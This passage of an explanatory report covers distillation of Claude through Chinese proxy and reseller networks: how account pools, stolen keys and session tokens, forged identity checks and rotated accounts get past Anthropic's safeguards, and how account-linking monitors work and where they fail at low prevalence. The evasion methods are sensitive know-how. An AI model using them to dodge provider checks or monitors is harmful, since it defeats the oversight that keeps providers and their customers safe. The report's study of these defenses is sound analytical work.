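# How Anthropic blocks the proxy and account networks used to harvest Claude's outputs

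## What Anthropic announced in October 2026 and why harvesters need proxy networks

Claude is a family of large language models that the American company Anthropic sells as a chat assistant and as a service for software developers. Some other AI developers collect Claude's answers in bulk and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic forbids this, and it does not sell Claude in China, where the labs it has accused by name are based. Harvesters therefore rely largely on proxy services, which control large numbers of accounts, many under false or stolen identities, and use them to pass customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic has spent much of 2026 trying to find those accounts, close them, and make them less useful to their holders.

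Anthropic's blog post *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reported early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by "around 90 to 99 percent". Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same claim as a ratio, with the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write, and reasoning tokens are the ones Claude writes while working out an answer.) The two figures agree, since a 90 percent cut leaves a tenth and a 99 percent cut leaves a hundredth, but the ratio does not cover harvesters who collect only finished answers.

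Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts that it linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest press account of the other measures and sorts them into three groups. The first limits where anyone can reuse Claude's reasoning. On some recent models, for instance, accounts that use the API, the interface through which software sends requests to Claude, cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation and continue from there if they were opened after 31 August 2026. The second is a two-stage classifier, a model that sorts incoming requests and blocks those that try to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The third discourages repeated attempts with tighter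 usage limits for repeat offenders and charges for some blocked requests.

Proxy networks play a smaller part in the announcement than the headlines might suggest. Anthropic wrote that distillers often work through "networks of fraudulent accounts". 许 mentions proxy networks once, under the limits on reuse. By stopping edits to the conversation history, Anthropic closed a path that attackers had used, through such networks, to try repeatedly for protected reasoning. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), a shorter news item, says more generally that the safeguards make it harder to probe Claude's protected reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks. None of these accounts describes a separate filter that recognizes and blocks proxy traffic.

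The technical documentation fits the narrower reading. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic guide for developers, lists what a piece of returned reasoning is tied to: the instructions, tools and messages that came before it, the model, and, for some models, the account that produced it. The list does not include whether a reseller stands between the customer and Claude. So a proxy service can still pass requests along, but the change affects how much its customers can get out of the replies. Finding and closing the accounts is separate work that Anthropic began well before October.

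### How distillation works, and when it is legitimate

Suppose a developer wants a small, cheap model that can find mistakes in computer programs. The developer picks a large model that already does this well, called the teacher, sends it 100,000 short programs, asks why each one gives the wrong result, and saves every reply. Each question and its reply form a training pair. The developer then trains the small model, called the student, on these pairs. For each pair, the training software computes the probability the student assigns to each token of the teacher's reply, then adjusts the student's internal numbers to make the reply slightly more probable.

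For a question x and a reply of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the quantity that training pushes down is

L = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T,

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the reply, given the question and the part of the reply before it. L would reach zero if the student predicted every word of the teacher's reply with certainty. In practice it never gets there, and it does not need to. After enough pairs the student handles new programs in something like the teacher's way.

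Nothing in this procedure requires access to the teacher's insides. An ordinary customer account is enough, and that is the root of Anthropic's problem. (A developer that owns the teacher does have an advantage. It can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher gave to words it did not choose, whereas a customer of Claude gets only the text.)

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of harvesting Claude on a large scale. According to the post, harvesters can use Claude not only for its finished replies but also to produce tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade against a rubric, so Claude supplied the scores. A model trained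 this way can learn from Claude's judgement of its attempts without copying any of Claude's sentences.

Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and notes that leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A developer can also distill someone else's model if the owner allows it. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, large-scale distillation without the owner's permission, though the computation is the same. The label is Anthropic's own, and its February accusation rested on breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, not on a court ruling.

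Harvesting is hard to block because a request to explain a bug looks the same whether it comes from a programmer or from a lab collecting training data. The two differ in who is asking, how often they ask, and what they do with the reply, none of which a provider can determine from a single request.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Current models usually write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. For example, a program might be meant to print every item in a list but miss the last one because its loop runs over `range(len(items) - 1)`. The one-line answer is to remove the "- 1". The trace might first work out that Python numbers the list's five items 0 to 4, that the loop's range stops at 3, and that the subtraction therefore keeps the program from reaching item 4.

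A student trained only on the answer has to infer how the program led to the correction. If the training pair includes the trace, y in the formula above contains every intermediate step, and training corrects the student on each one. The trace adds little for a one-line bug. But when the teacher reads a dozen files, tests a wrong guess and abandons it, the trace contains most of what a student could usefully learn, and the final answer contains very little of it.

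Anthropic tried to measure the difference. 许 reports that a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. The model being tested receives a project's code and a user's description of a fault or missing feature, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The set is called "Verified" because human reviewers checked the problems beforehand to remove unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The student trained on full traces solved 402 problems, 43 more than the one trained on summaries, and so had about 30 percent fewer failures.

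The comparison with summaries is the one that matters commercially, because customers ordinarily get to read no more than a summary. The API returns the full reasoning only in an encrypted thinking block, which the developer's software sends back on the next turn so that Claude can continue from it. The experiment therefore gives a rough measure of what a harvester gains by getting past the encryption.

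The report by 许 gives no score, though, for a student trained only on final answers or for the student before any distillation. Without those scores, 71.8 percent could mean that summaries already transfer most of Claude's skill, or that the student was good at programming to begin with. If summaries transfer that much, a defense that protects only the full traces still leaves harvesters with a useful product. Anthropic, which ran the test, also has an interest in showing that what it protects is valuable. OpenAI, its main American competitor, seems to agree about the value. Its 20 November 2026 post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, has a section on why protecting exact reasoning traces matters for cyber safety.

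### Anthropic's reasons for concern

Anthropic gives two main reasons for objecting to this, beyond the loss to its own business. First, it argues that distillation lets companies build models close to the best available and release them without comparable safeguards, so that people could use them to do serious harm in biology or cybersecurity. Its example is the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it says distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. 杨 identifies the resulting model as GLM-5.3.

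The mechanism is plausible. A harvester chooses the questions, keeps the useful replies, and has no reason to keep the refusals, so the student model learns mostly skill. But the student's developer can still add safeguards afterwards, so the argument rests on a claim about what these companies do in practice. In the February post, Anthropic wrote that such models "are unlikely to retain those safeguards" and added that the danger multiplies if a lab publishes the model for anyone to download.

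The other reason is the American lead. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Anthropic supports those controls. In Anthropic's view, distillation lets Chinese labs regain some of what the controls deny them. It also misleads observers, who see a Chinese model catch up quickly and conclude that the controls have failed, when the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities that came from American models. Anthropic adds that harvesting on this scale requires advanced chips, so it considers the practice an argument for the controls.

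How much this matters depends on how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation, which can't be determined from Anthropic's count of exchanges. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models, but called it "far from the only factor". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wanted policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. Both positions are compatible with everything Anthropic has reported about the harvesting itself, because the dispute is over how much the harvested outputs help the labs that collect them.

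### The routes to Claude, and why one account is not enough

Customers can reach Claude in three ways. The simplest is a subscription, where a person pays Anthropic a monthly fee to use Claude, up to a usage limit, in a chat window or through Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The second is the API, which lets software use Claude. A developer opens an account, receives an API key (a secret string that identifies the account and works for whoever holds it) and pays by the token. The third is through the large cloud companies, which offer Claude inside their own services. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) listed Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry among the places where businesses run Claude.

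The meaning of "account" depends on the platform through which a customer uses Claude. When Anthropic ties reasoning to its owner, it treats the owner as the customer's organization on its own API and on Microsoft Foundry, the customer's AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and a Google Cloud project on the Google-managed service. Someone who loses an organization on the API may still have a working AWS account.

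A Chinese lab cannot use any of these routes under its own name. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, such as one in Singapore, so the lab needs accounts that appear to belong to someone else.

It also needs many of them, because of the volume. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February came to more than 16 million exchanges, an exchange being one request to Claude together with its response. No subscription allows anything close to that. A single API account might in principle carry a large share of it, given a high enough limit, but it would stand out at once, and a single ban would end the campaign. The labs instead spread the traffic over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That works out at some 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a coding agent could get through in a few days. (The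 average hides a lot of variation. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million exchanges, and DeepSeek for about 150,000.)

Spreading requests across many accounts also makes bans less effective. Anthropic calls such a network of accounts a "hydra cluster" and says it has no single point of failure, because when one account is banned, another replaces it. The accounts are spread across Anthropic's own API and third-party clouds, so that no one company sees all the traffic.

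Keeping thousands of accounts running takes a steady supply of identities, payment methods and replacements for accounts Anthropic closes. Some of that supply may be stolen from real customers. In its September post, Anthropic reported thefts of business customers' credentials in misuse cases generally, and said these are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A lab that trains models has little reason to build such an operation itself, because commercial proxy services already run them. Anthropic found one such service mixing harvesters' requests with those of unrelated customers.

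## The market that resells access to Claude

Most customers of the proxy services are people in China who want Claude for their own work, not AI labs. They buy access from what Chinese users call transfer stations, which advertise openly on Telegram, GitHub and the shopping site Taobao. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the fullest account of the trade. It draws heavily on interviews and on public discussions among developers, and some of its claims lack independent verification, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and *Free tokens for sale*, a study by the American login-software company Okta, have since supported several of those claims.

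### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai asks Claude to fix a bug. She has already paid a transfer station in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and the station has issued her a key. Her software sends the request to the station's server outside China. The server checks her key and balance, picks an account from its pool, and forwards the request to Anthropic with that account's credentials. The station receives Claude's answer through the account, passes it to her, and deducts the cost from her balance. Her next request may go through a different account.

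Anthropic sees the text of the request, the name and payment details on the account, and a network address. The address belongs to the station's server or, if the station also uses a residential proxy, to an ordinary home in a country where Anthropic sells Claude, so nothing in the connection leads back to Shanghai. The programmer sees an answer, along with a model name and token count that the station reports and the programmer can't check. If someone stole the account's key from a real business, that business sees its bill grow.

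The station's operator can read, change and keep everything that passes through it. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the connections on either side of the station separately and the station decrypts the request in between.

In one case Anthropic describes, an account with a randomly generated email address drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour on the application. Its text pointed to a state-associated laboratory, but the account itself led only to the reseller, who logged in through proxies that an already banned account farm had also used.

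### Where the accounts come from

Hardly anyone runs the whole operation alone. According to Qian, account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, other firms supply foreign phone numbers for the sign-up check, and card merchants provide ways to pay foreign bills from China. Programmers study Anthropic's software for changes in its checks. The station buys from these suppliers, replaces accounts as Anthropic closes them, and collects the customers' money. A station therefore loses accounts when Anthropic bans them, but the merchants who sold them stay in business.

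A new station doesn't need much original programming either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of various companies' models, 11 of which ran on existing open-source software for pooling and redistributing access. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into an API, 93 percent of them created in 2026. About a fifth of the routes it traced (304 of 1,588) could select or rotate accounts. Claude was a minor source, though, as only two of the 76 projects the search started from drew on Claude's website.

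Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a government document and a live selfie, and identity brokers now help resellers get past this check. They can use AI to forge a document and animate a face. If that fails, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the check themselves. Qian learned of this from informal conversations and desk research and gives no figure for how often it happens. Brokers previously did something similar with Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises, selling scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. Someone who lets a broker use their face may later find it linked to a fraudulent bank account.

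Other accounts have real owners who know nothing about the arrangement. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. Okta's follow-up study, *Signing in without actually signing in*, examined data that criminals had gathered with infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and keys from infected computers, and had released free on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 machines and included 561 session tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 had not expired. A session token keeps a browser logged in, and a thief who copies one can often use the account without a password. The data also included 24 working API keys, all for other companies' services. Okta did not trace any of these tokens or keys to a transfer station, so the study shows that stolen credentials are available but not who buys them. Three recent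 thefts of AI access cost the victims $25,000, $600,000 and nearly $1 million.

Some resellers also say they use the credits that companies give to new customers. Anthropic gives a new API account $5. In July 2026 Amazon's cloud service offered $100, and another $100 for completing certain activities. A reseller called Poison Claude told its customers that it pools accounts with Amazon's bonus and charges 5 to 15 percent of the official token price. At that rate $100 of credit brings in at most $15, so the operator must be getting accounts for less than that. Another service, Ecomagent, claimed to use startup credits, which Okta says can be as much as $100,000 from Anthropic and $350,000 from Google.

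Resellers also buy other customers' unused quota, exploit educational and corporate discounts, and split a $200 monthly subscription among several people, each with an hourly allowance. Sharing a subscription works because heavy use of a flat-price plan yields far more tokens than the same money would buy through the API.

Some of these practices, such as paying with a stolen card, using a stolen key or passing an identity check with a forged document, are fraud or theft. Others, such as splitting a subscription or reselling spare quota, may only breach a contract. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also lists the pooling of free credits among the tactics that may be technically legal, but that seems too lenient when the accounts use invented names and the offer allows one bonus per customer. Hou and colleagues examined the terms of 62 AI services and found that 58 explicitly prohibited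 at least one of the practices they studied, such as account sharing or redistribution. Transfer stations also break Chinese rules that require AI services to register and undergo a security assessment, but Qian reports that most small ones escape punishment.

### Who buys, and for how much

The customers include professors, students, hobbyists, individual developers, companies that use Claude internally, and firms that build it into their own products. Some buy wholesale and resell to individuals on Taobao. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (June 2026), *WIRED* reporters who visited China describe meeting academics and engineers at several technology companies who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Many users had opened their own accounts with a foreign phone number and payment card, then lost them without warning, and a transfer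 station lets them use Claude without maintaining such an account.

Zhang and colleagues looked at papers from two major 2024 AI conferences and found 92 whose published code called a commercial language model. In 21 of them, the code used at least one unofficial reseller. They also searched more widely and found the 17 resellers' addresses in the code of 187 papers. These counts cover all models, not just Claude, but they suggest that resold access is a fairly normal research tool in places where the official service is unavailable.

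Some customers are criminals. A Chinese app studio used resold access to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Nobody has published how many customers the whole market has. Poison Claude accidentally exposed that it had 881 users, and Ecomagent had under 1,000. Okta thinks the Chinese-language services are much larger.

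The usual price in China is 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 14 cents, a discount of 86 percent. Qian says discounts generally range from 70 to 90 percent and are occasionally larger.

A station that bought its tokens at full price would lose 86 cents on each of these sales. Chinese developers explain the gap with the phrase "one fish, three meals". The station gets its access cheaply through the suppliers above. It may also cheat by serving a weaker model under Claude's name or by charging for tokens the customer did not need. It can also sell the saved conversations, which some developers consider the real source of profit.

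Ordinary customers therefore help finance harvesting, even if they have never heard of distillation. Their payments support the account merchants, phone services and identity brokers that harvesters also rely on. Their requests also help hide the harvesters' requests, because proxy services mix the two. If a lab spreads a million requests over 5,000 accounts, and each account also carries 1,000 requests from programmers, then only 200 of the 1,200 requests Anthropic sees on each account are harvesting, and the rest are ordinary programming work.

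When a dozen strangers share an account, harvesting is harder to find but reselling is easier to notice, because they work on different projects, in different styles and at odd hours. Reselling to unsupported regions already breaks the rules, so Anthropic can close the account without working out which of its users was a lab.

### Whether resellers deliver the model they sell

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research center in Germany, tested the suspicion that resellers swap models. They bought access to eight models from each of three resellers, chosen from the 17 in their study. (Articles about the study often say that it audited all 17.) Using a method called fingerprinting, they asked each model a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 45.83 percent, the answers matched a model other than the one advertised.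 The method was right 96 percent of the time on six test services the researchers had set up themselves, so error alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Four of the 11 don't look like cheating, because the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Others look more like cheating. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model anyone can download.

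The study's most quoted result is that accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82 percent with Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash to about 37 percent with the resellers. Qian cites this as evidence of model swapping, but the fingerprints for that model matched Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers. Something was badly wrong with the service, but the test doesn't show what. The researchers did not test Claude.

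In an audit published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues bought access to Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or both from 20 resellers. Ten charged less than the official service, and ten charged the same or more. For each model, they wrote 25 questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper substitutes often miss. They asked each question five times and compared the results with fresh answers from the official API. Seven of the ten cheaper resellers did measurably worse than the official API on at least one model, as did two of the other ten. For Claude alone, the counts were six and two. The worst reseller answered 41 percent of the Claude questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly.

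The link with price is only suggestive, because with samples this small, a gap as large as seven to two would appear about 7 percent of the time even if price made no difference (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test on 35 pairs of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven pairs had gained or lost a flag. A poor score also does not show which model produced the answers, because hidden instructions or altered settings can make answers worse too.

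Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36, while three resellers reported more than 4,400. The researchers could compare the reported counts with actual charges at only one of the five, which did bill for the extra tokens.

Wu and colleagues sampled only services that had an English website and accepted payment by card or PayPal, which leaves out the typical transfer station. Still, given both audits, it is hard to believe that a cheap reseller reliably delivers what it advertises.

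This also harms harvesters, because a lab that pays for Claude's answers and receives a weaker model's will train its own model on the wrong data. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test the lab can use to check. The test repeatedly asks a service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and identifies the model by how often it picks each option. It takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. It is less reliable when a reseller swaps only some requests, and a careful reseller could recognize the test questions and send only those to the real model.

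### Whether anyone can beat this market

In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, published on the national-security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) argues that the US government has little chance of dismantling this market. Students, developers and companies will pay for Claude whether or not any lab is harvesting its outputs. Suppliers have so far found a way around every barrier, from phone checks to live selfies. Uren expects them to adapt to anything short of withdrawing a model from everyone, and the conversations that labs train on would keep accumulating as a by-product. Uren sees more promise in penalties for particular companies but doubts that Washington will impose them. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

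As a forecast about the market, this is convincing. But Anthropic can live with a market that survives. Its problem is bulk harvesting, and for that it needs only to make large numbers of accounts expensive and short-lived. Okta makes a similar case about fake sign-ups. If AI companies required every new customer to register a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, a determined person could still open an account, but the automated mass registration behind services like Poison Claude would stop paying. (Okta sells passkey support, and its observation that no sign-up fraud it tracks has yet used passkeys may only mean that few fraudsters have needed to.)

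Poison Claude's prices show how thin the margin can be. A reseller loses money on an account that brings in $15 if it costs $30 to open. Subscriptions and stolen keys bring in much more per account, so a $30 charge would do less harm to resellers who rely on them.

A harvester's account cost per exchange is the price of an account divided by the number of exchanges it carries before Anthropic closes it. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If each account had cost $30, the price of an iris scan, the 24,000 accounts would have cost $720,000, or about 4.5 cents per exchange. If Anthropic had closed each account after 50 exchanges, the same 16 million exchanges would have required 320,000 accounts and $9.6 million. A large company could afford that, but it would have more difficulty finding 320,000 people willing to show their faces.

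However, labs can pay more than students can. If prices rise, hobbyists will probably leave first and harvesters last. The harvesters would then have to pay more of the network's costs and have less ordinary traffic to hide in, but they might well accept that for data they can't get elsewhere.

Resale prices are a rough check on whether any of this is happening, since tokens should get more expensive as accounts get scarcer. The early evidence isn't encouraging for Anthropic. Its selfie checks began in April 2026, but in May Qian still found tokens selling at about a tenth of the official price. Poison Claude was charging 5 to 15 percent of the official price that summer.

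## The 20,000-account network of February 2026 and how linked accounts are found

To shut accounts down soon after they open, Anthropic has to find them quickly, and finding them one at a time is too slow when an operator has thousands. Much of what Anthropic has said publicly about linking accounts comes from its 23 February 2026 post about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

### The three campaigns

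Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax mainly collected examples of Claude writing code and using tools, which are other programs it calls during a task, such as a search engine. Moonshot wanted those too, along with data analysis, computer vision and material for agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek collected examples of reasoning and grading. It also asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

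The three campaigns differ so much in size that it hardly makes sense to group them. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as barely enough for a serious experiment. For the other two labs, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and arrives at 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is a lot of data if his guess about length is right, since his own team used about 20 billion tokens for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model.

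The proxy service that mixed harvesting with unrelated customers' requests ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Anthropic did not say which of the labs bought access from it, or how many of its accounts are among the 24,000 Anthropic counted across the three campaigns combined. If nearly all of them are, this one operator supplied about five-sixths of that total and mattered more than any one lab. But the labs may have used only a small part of its pool.

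Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch suggests that somebody controlled the accounts centrally, though it proves little by itself because many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. It also means that a harvester with accounts already in place can start copying a new model almost at once, which leaves Anthropic very little time to add safeguards after a release.

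### Why a limit on each account would not have helped

The average of 670 exchanges per account covers the whole of the campaigns. Whether that is a lot depends on how long they took, so a more useful measure, and one that allows comparison with later cases, is exchanges per account per day:

rate = exchanges ÷ (accounts × days)

Anthropic gave no start or end dates in February, so nobody outside the company can work out how many exchanges the average account made per day. It would be about 22 if the campaigns lasted 30 days and about 7 if they lasted 90. At either rate, the average harvesting account would have stayed well below a cap of 100 exchanges a day, while an honest developer whose coding agent sends three requests a minute would have hit it in about half an hour.

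Moonshot's accounts were busier than the average. Anthropic says there were "hundreds" of them, and even 999 accounts would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges each. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic says made it harder to see that the accounts belonged to one operation. A provider can notice that an account is busy without knowing which other accounts are linked to it.

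### From a suspicious request to a group of accounts

Detection can start with the text of the requests. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". The harvesting was recognizable because variations of this otherwise ordinary prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also has classifiers that look for requests to write out the kind of reasoning that is useful for training.

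Anthropic can only identify an account from its text once the account has sent enough of it. To find the others, Anthropic looks for things the accounts have in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and their requests followed identical patterns with coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which means spreading work over several machines so that none is overloaded. Accounts can also share network addresses or metadata, which is the information sent with a request besides its text, such as the time and the software that sent it. The shared proxies in the orthopoxvirus case are evidence of this kind.

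Anthropic has not published how it weighs these signals against each other, but a small invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose it is looking at five accounts:

| Account | Payment card | Network address | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | card 1 | university | data-analyst template |
| B | card 1 | home connection | data-analyst template |
| C | card 2 | university | data-analyst template |
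| D | card 2 | cloud server | ordinary programming |
| E | card 3 | university | chemistry homework |

The crudest rule links any two accounts that share anything. It puts all five accounts in one group, because E has the same address as A and C. But E belongs to an innocent student whose university sends everyone's traffic through one address. Commercial VPNs, which hide their customers' own addresses, do the same. If 4,000 Claude customers use that address, this rule links nearly eight million pairs of people.

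A better rule gives more weight to matches that are rare among strangers. A standard way to set the weight is

w = log₁₀(p ÷ q),

where p is the share of pairs under one operator that match on the signal, and q is the share of unrelated pairs that match. Say that p is one in ten for every signal. If one unrelated pair in 100,000 shares a card, a shared card scores 4. If one in 10,000 sends the same template, that scores 3, and if one in 100 shares a busy address, that scores 1. Anthropic could then add up the scores for each pair (which assumes that the signals are independent of one another) and link any two accounts that reach 4.

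A and B share a card and the template and score 7. A and C share the template and the address and score 4. C and D share a card and also score 4. B and C share only the template, but both link to A, and D links to C, so all four are in one group. E scores 1 with A and with C, so it is not in the group.

Account D has never sent a suspicious request. It may be a spare that the operator is keeping for when Anthropic bans A, in which case the method has caught it early. Or D may belong to the real owner of card 2, whose number someone stole and used to open C. The score is the same in both cases. Because so much of this market runs on stolen cards and keys, the second explanation is plausible, and someone should check why each account is in the group before banning all of them. For instance, an account that is two years older than the others is more likely to belong to a victim.

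The scores also become unreliable when there are too many accounts. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, and if one pair in 100,000 shares a card only because the users belong to the same family or small firm, that alone creates five million false links. So it helps to start with a few accounts whose requests already look like harvesting and search for accounts linked to them.

Once it has a group, Anthropic tries to identify the organization behind it before acting. Anthropic explained in September 2026 that it does this "instead of banning proxy accounts individually" so that it can act against the whole operation. In the example, if Anthropic bans only A, the operator moves A's requests to D and learns which account was detected, whereas banning all four together forces the operator to start again.

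The drawback is that the harvesting continues during the investigation. By October, Anthropic was often banning accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, which leaves little time to identify the company behind it. Anthropic may ban the obvious accounts first and trace their owner afterwards, but it has not said how it balances quick bans against investigation.

### Independent tests of account linking

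In February 2026, Anthropic mentioned "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools for finding coordinated activity, but did not explain how they work or how often they are wrong. Outside researchers have tested similar methods, mostly on simulated campaigns, and their results give some idea of what such tools could do.

Social networks had to deal with people running thousands of fake profiles long before chatbots existed. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014), a paper from Duke University and Facebook, described SynchroTrap, a system that groups accounts that do similar things at roughly the same time. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* proposed judging a whole cluster of accounts at once, because a single fake account with a believable name and profile may pass inspection. Harvesters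 are harder to catch this way because each of their accounts can ask Claude different questions, while fake profiles that promote a page all have to visit that page.

#### Looking at the questions

One approach is to ignore accounts at first and ask whether the traffic as a whole looks odd. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, did this with batches of 1,500 requests. They turned each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the batch with earlier harmless traffic, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

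MMD² = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within the harmless traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets contain the same mix of subjects, the three terms roughly cancel and the result is close to zero. If the batch is full of, say, medical questions that resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary traffic, the result rises. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than 95 percent of the values obtained by comparing harmless batches with each other, so it needs no examples of real attacks.

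The researchers tested it on 14 pairings of harvesting requests with normal ones. It caught every batch that consisted entirely of harvesting and raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of harmless batches. It caught 93.7 percent of batches when a tenth of the requests were harvesting, and 59 percent when a twentieth were (75 requests out of 1,500). PRADA, an older method for watching individual accounts that the researchers adapted for comparison, caught 18.9 percent at that lower level and raised more false alarms. These are good results, but an alarm only shows that harvesting is going on somewhere in the batch, not which accounts are doing it.

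In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), the independent researcher Khilar set a task closer to Anthropic's. Khilar treated each internet address in a large public log of real chatbot conversations as an account, then planted 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 maths questions a week, or about 33 each, so that none was busier than a typical user. The monitor summarizes what each account asks about and how that differs from the previous month's traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ in the same way, and raises an alarm if that group stands out more than the groups it found in earlier, harmless weeks.

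Khilar held back 17 weeks of the log until the design was final. In those weeks, three versions of the monitor caught the planted group 86, 97 and 100 percent of the time, with false alarms in just under 2 percent of cases. In earlier weeks, methods that looked at one account at a time had caught it at most 1 percent of the time. These results show that looking at accounts as a group can reveal a spread-out campaign that is nearly undetectable in any single account.

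There are three reasons not to expect such figures at Anthropic. First, the planted accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts under observation. When their share fell to 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no version that both worked and kept false alarms low. Harvesters probably make up much less than 2.5 percent of a large provider's accounts.

Real traffic also changes from week to week. Khilar ran Liu and colleagues' test on the same log and got false alarms in 11.6 percent of harmless cases, compared with 0.3 percent in Liu and colleagues' own experiment.

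Innocent people coordinate too. Khilar had ten accounts work through a public set of school maths problems, as a company might do to evaluate a model before buying it. One version of the monitor flagged them in 87 percent of cases, almost the same rate at which it caught the harvesters (86 percent). The monitor had learned to find groups with an unusual common interest, but it could not determine what they would do with the answers.

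Khilar shows that better software can't fully solve this. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like a campaign turns up in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. A test that catches the campaign with probability d must also flag the innocent group with probability d. This produces false alarms in π × d of weeks, so d can be at most α ÷ π. If such a group appears one week in ten and the provider tolerates a false alarm one week in a hundred, the provider can catch the campaign at most 10 percent of the time. To do better, it needs another kind of evidence, such as payment details or addresses.

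The two kinds work well together. On its own, Khilar's monitor usually identified only 6 to 16 of the 50 planted accounts, although almost all the accounts it named were guilty. But when Khilar gave it 30 percent of the group to start from, it recovered 96 to 100 percent of the whole group. (This test was generous, because the method knew in advance how large the group was.)

#### Looking at the clock

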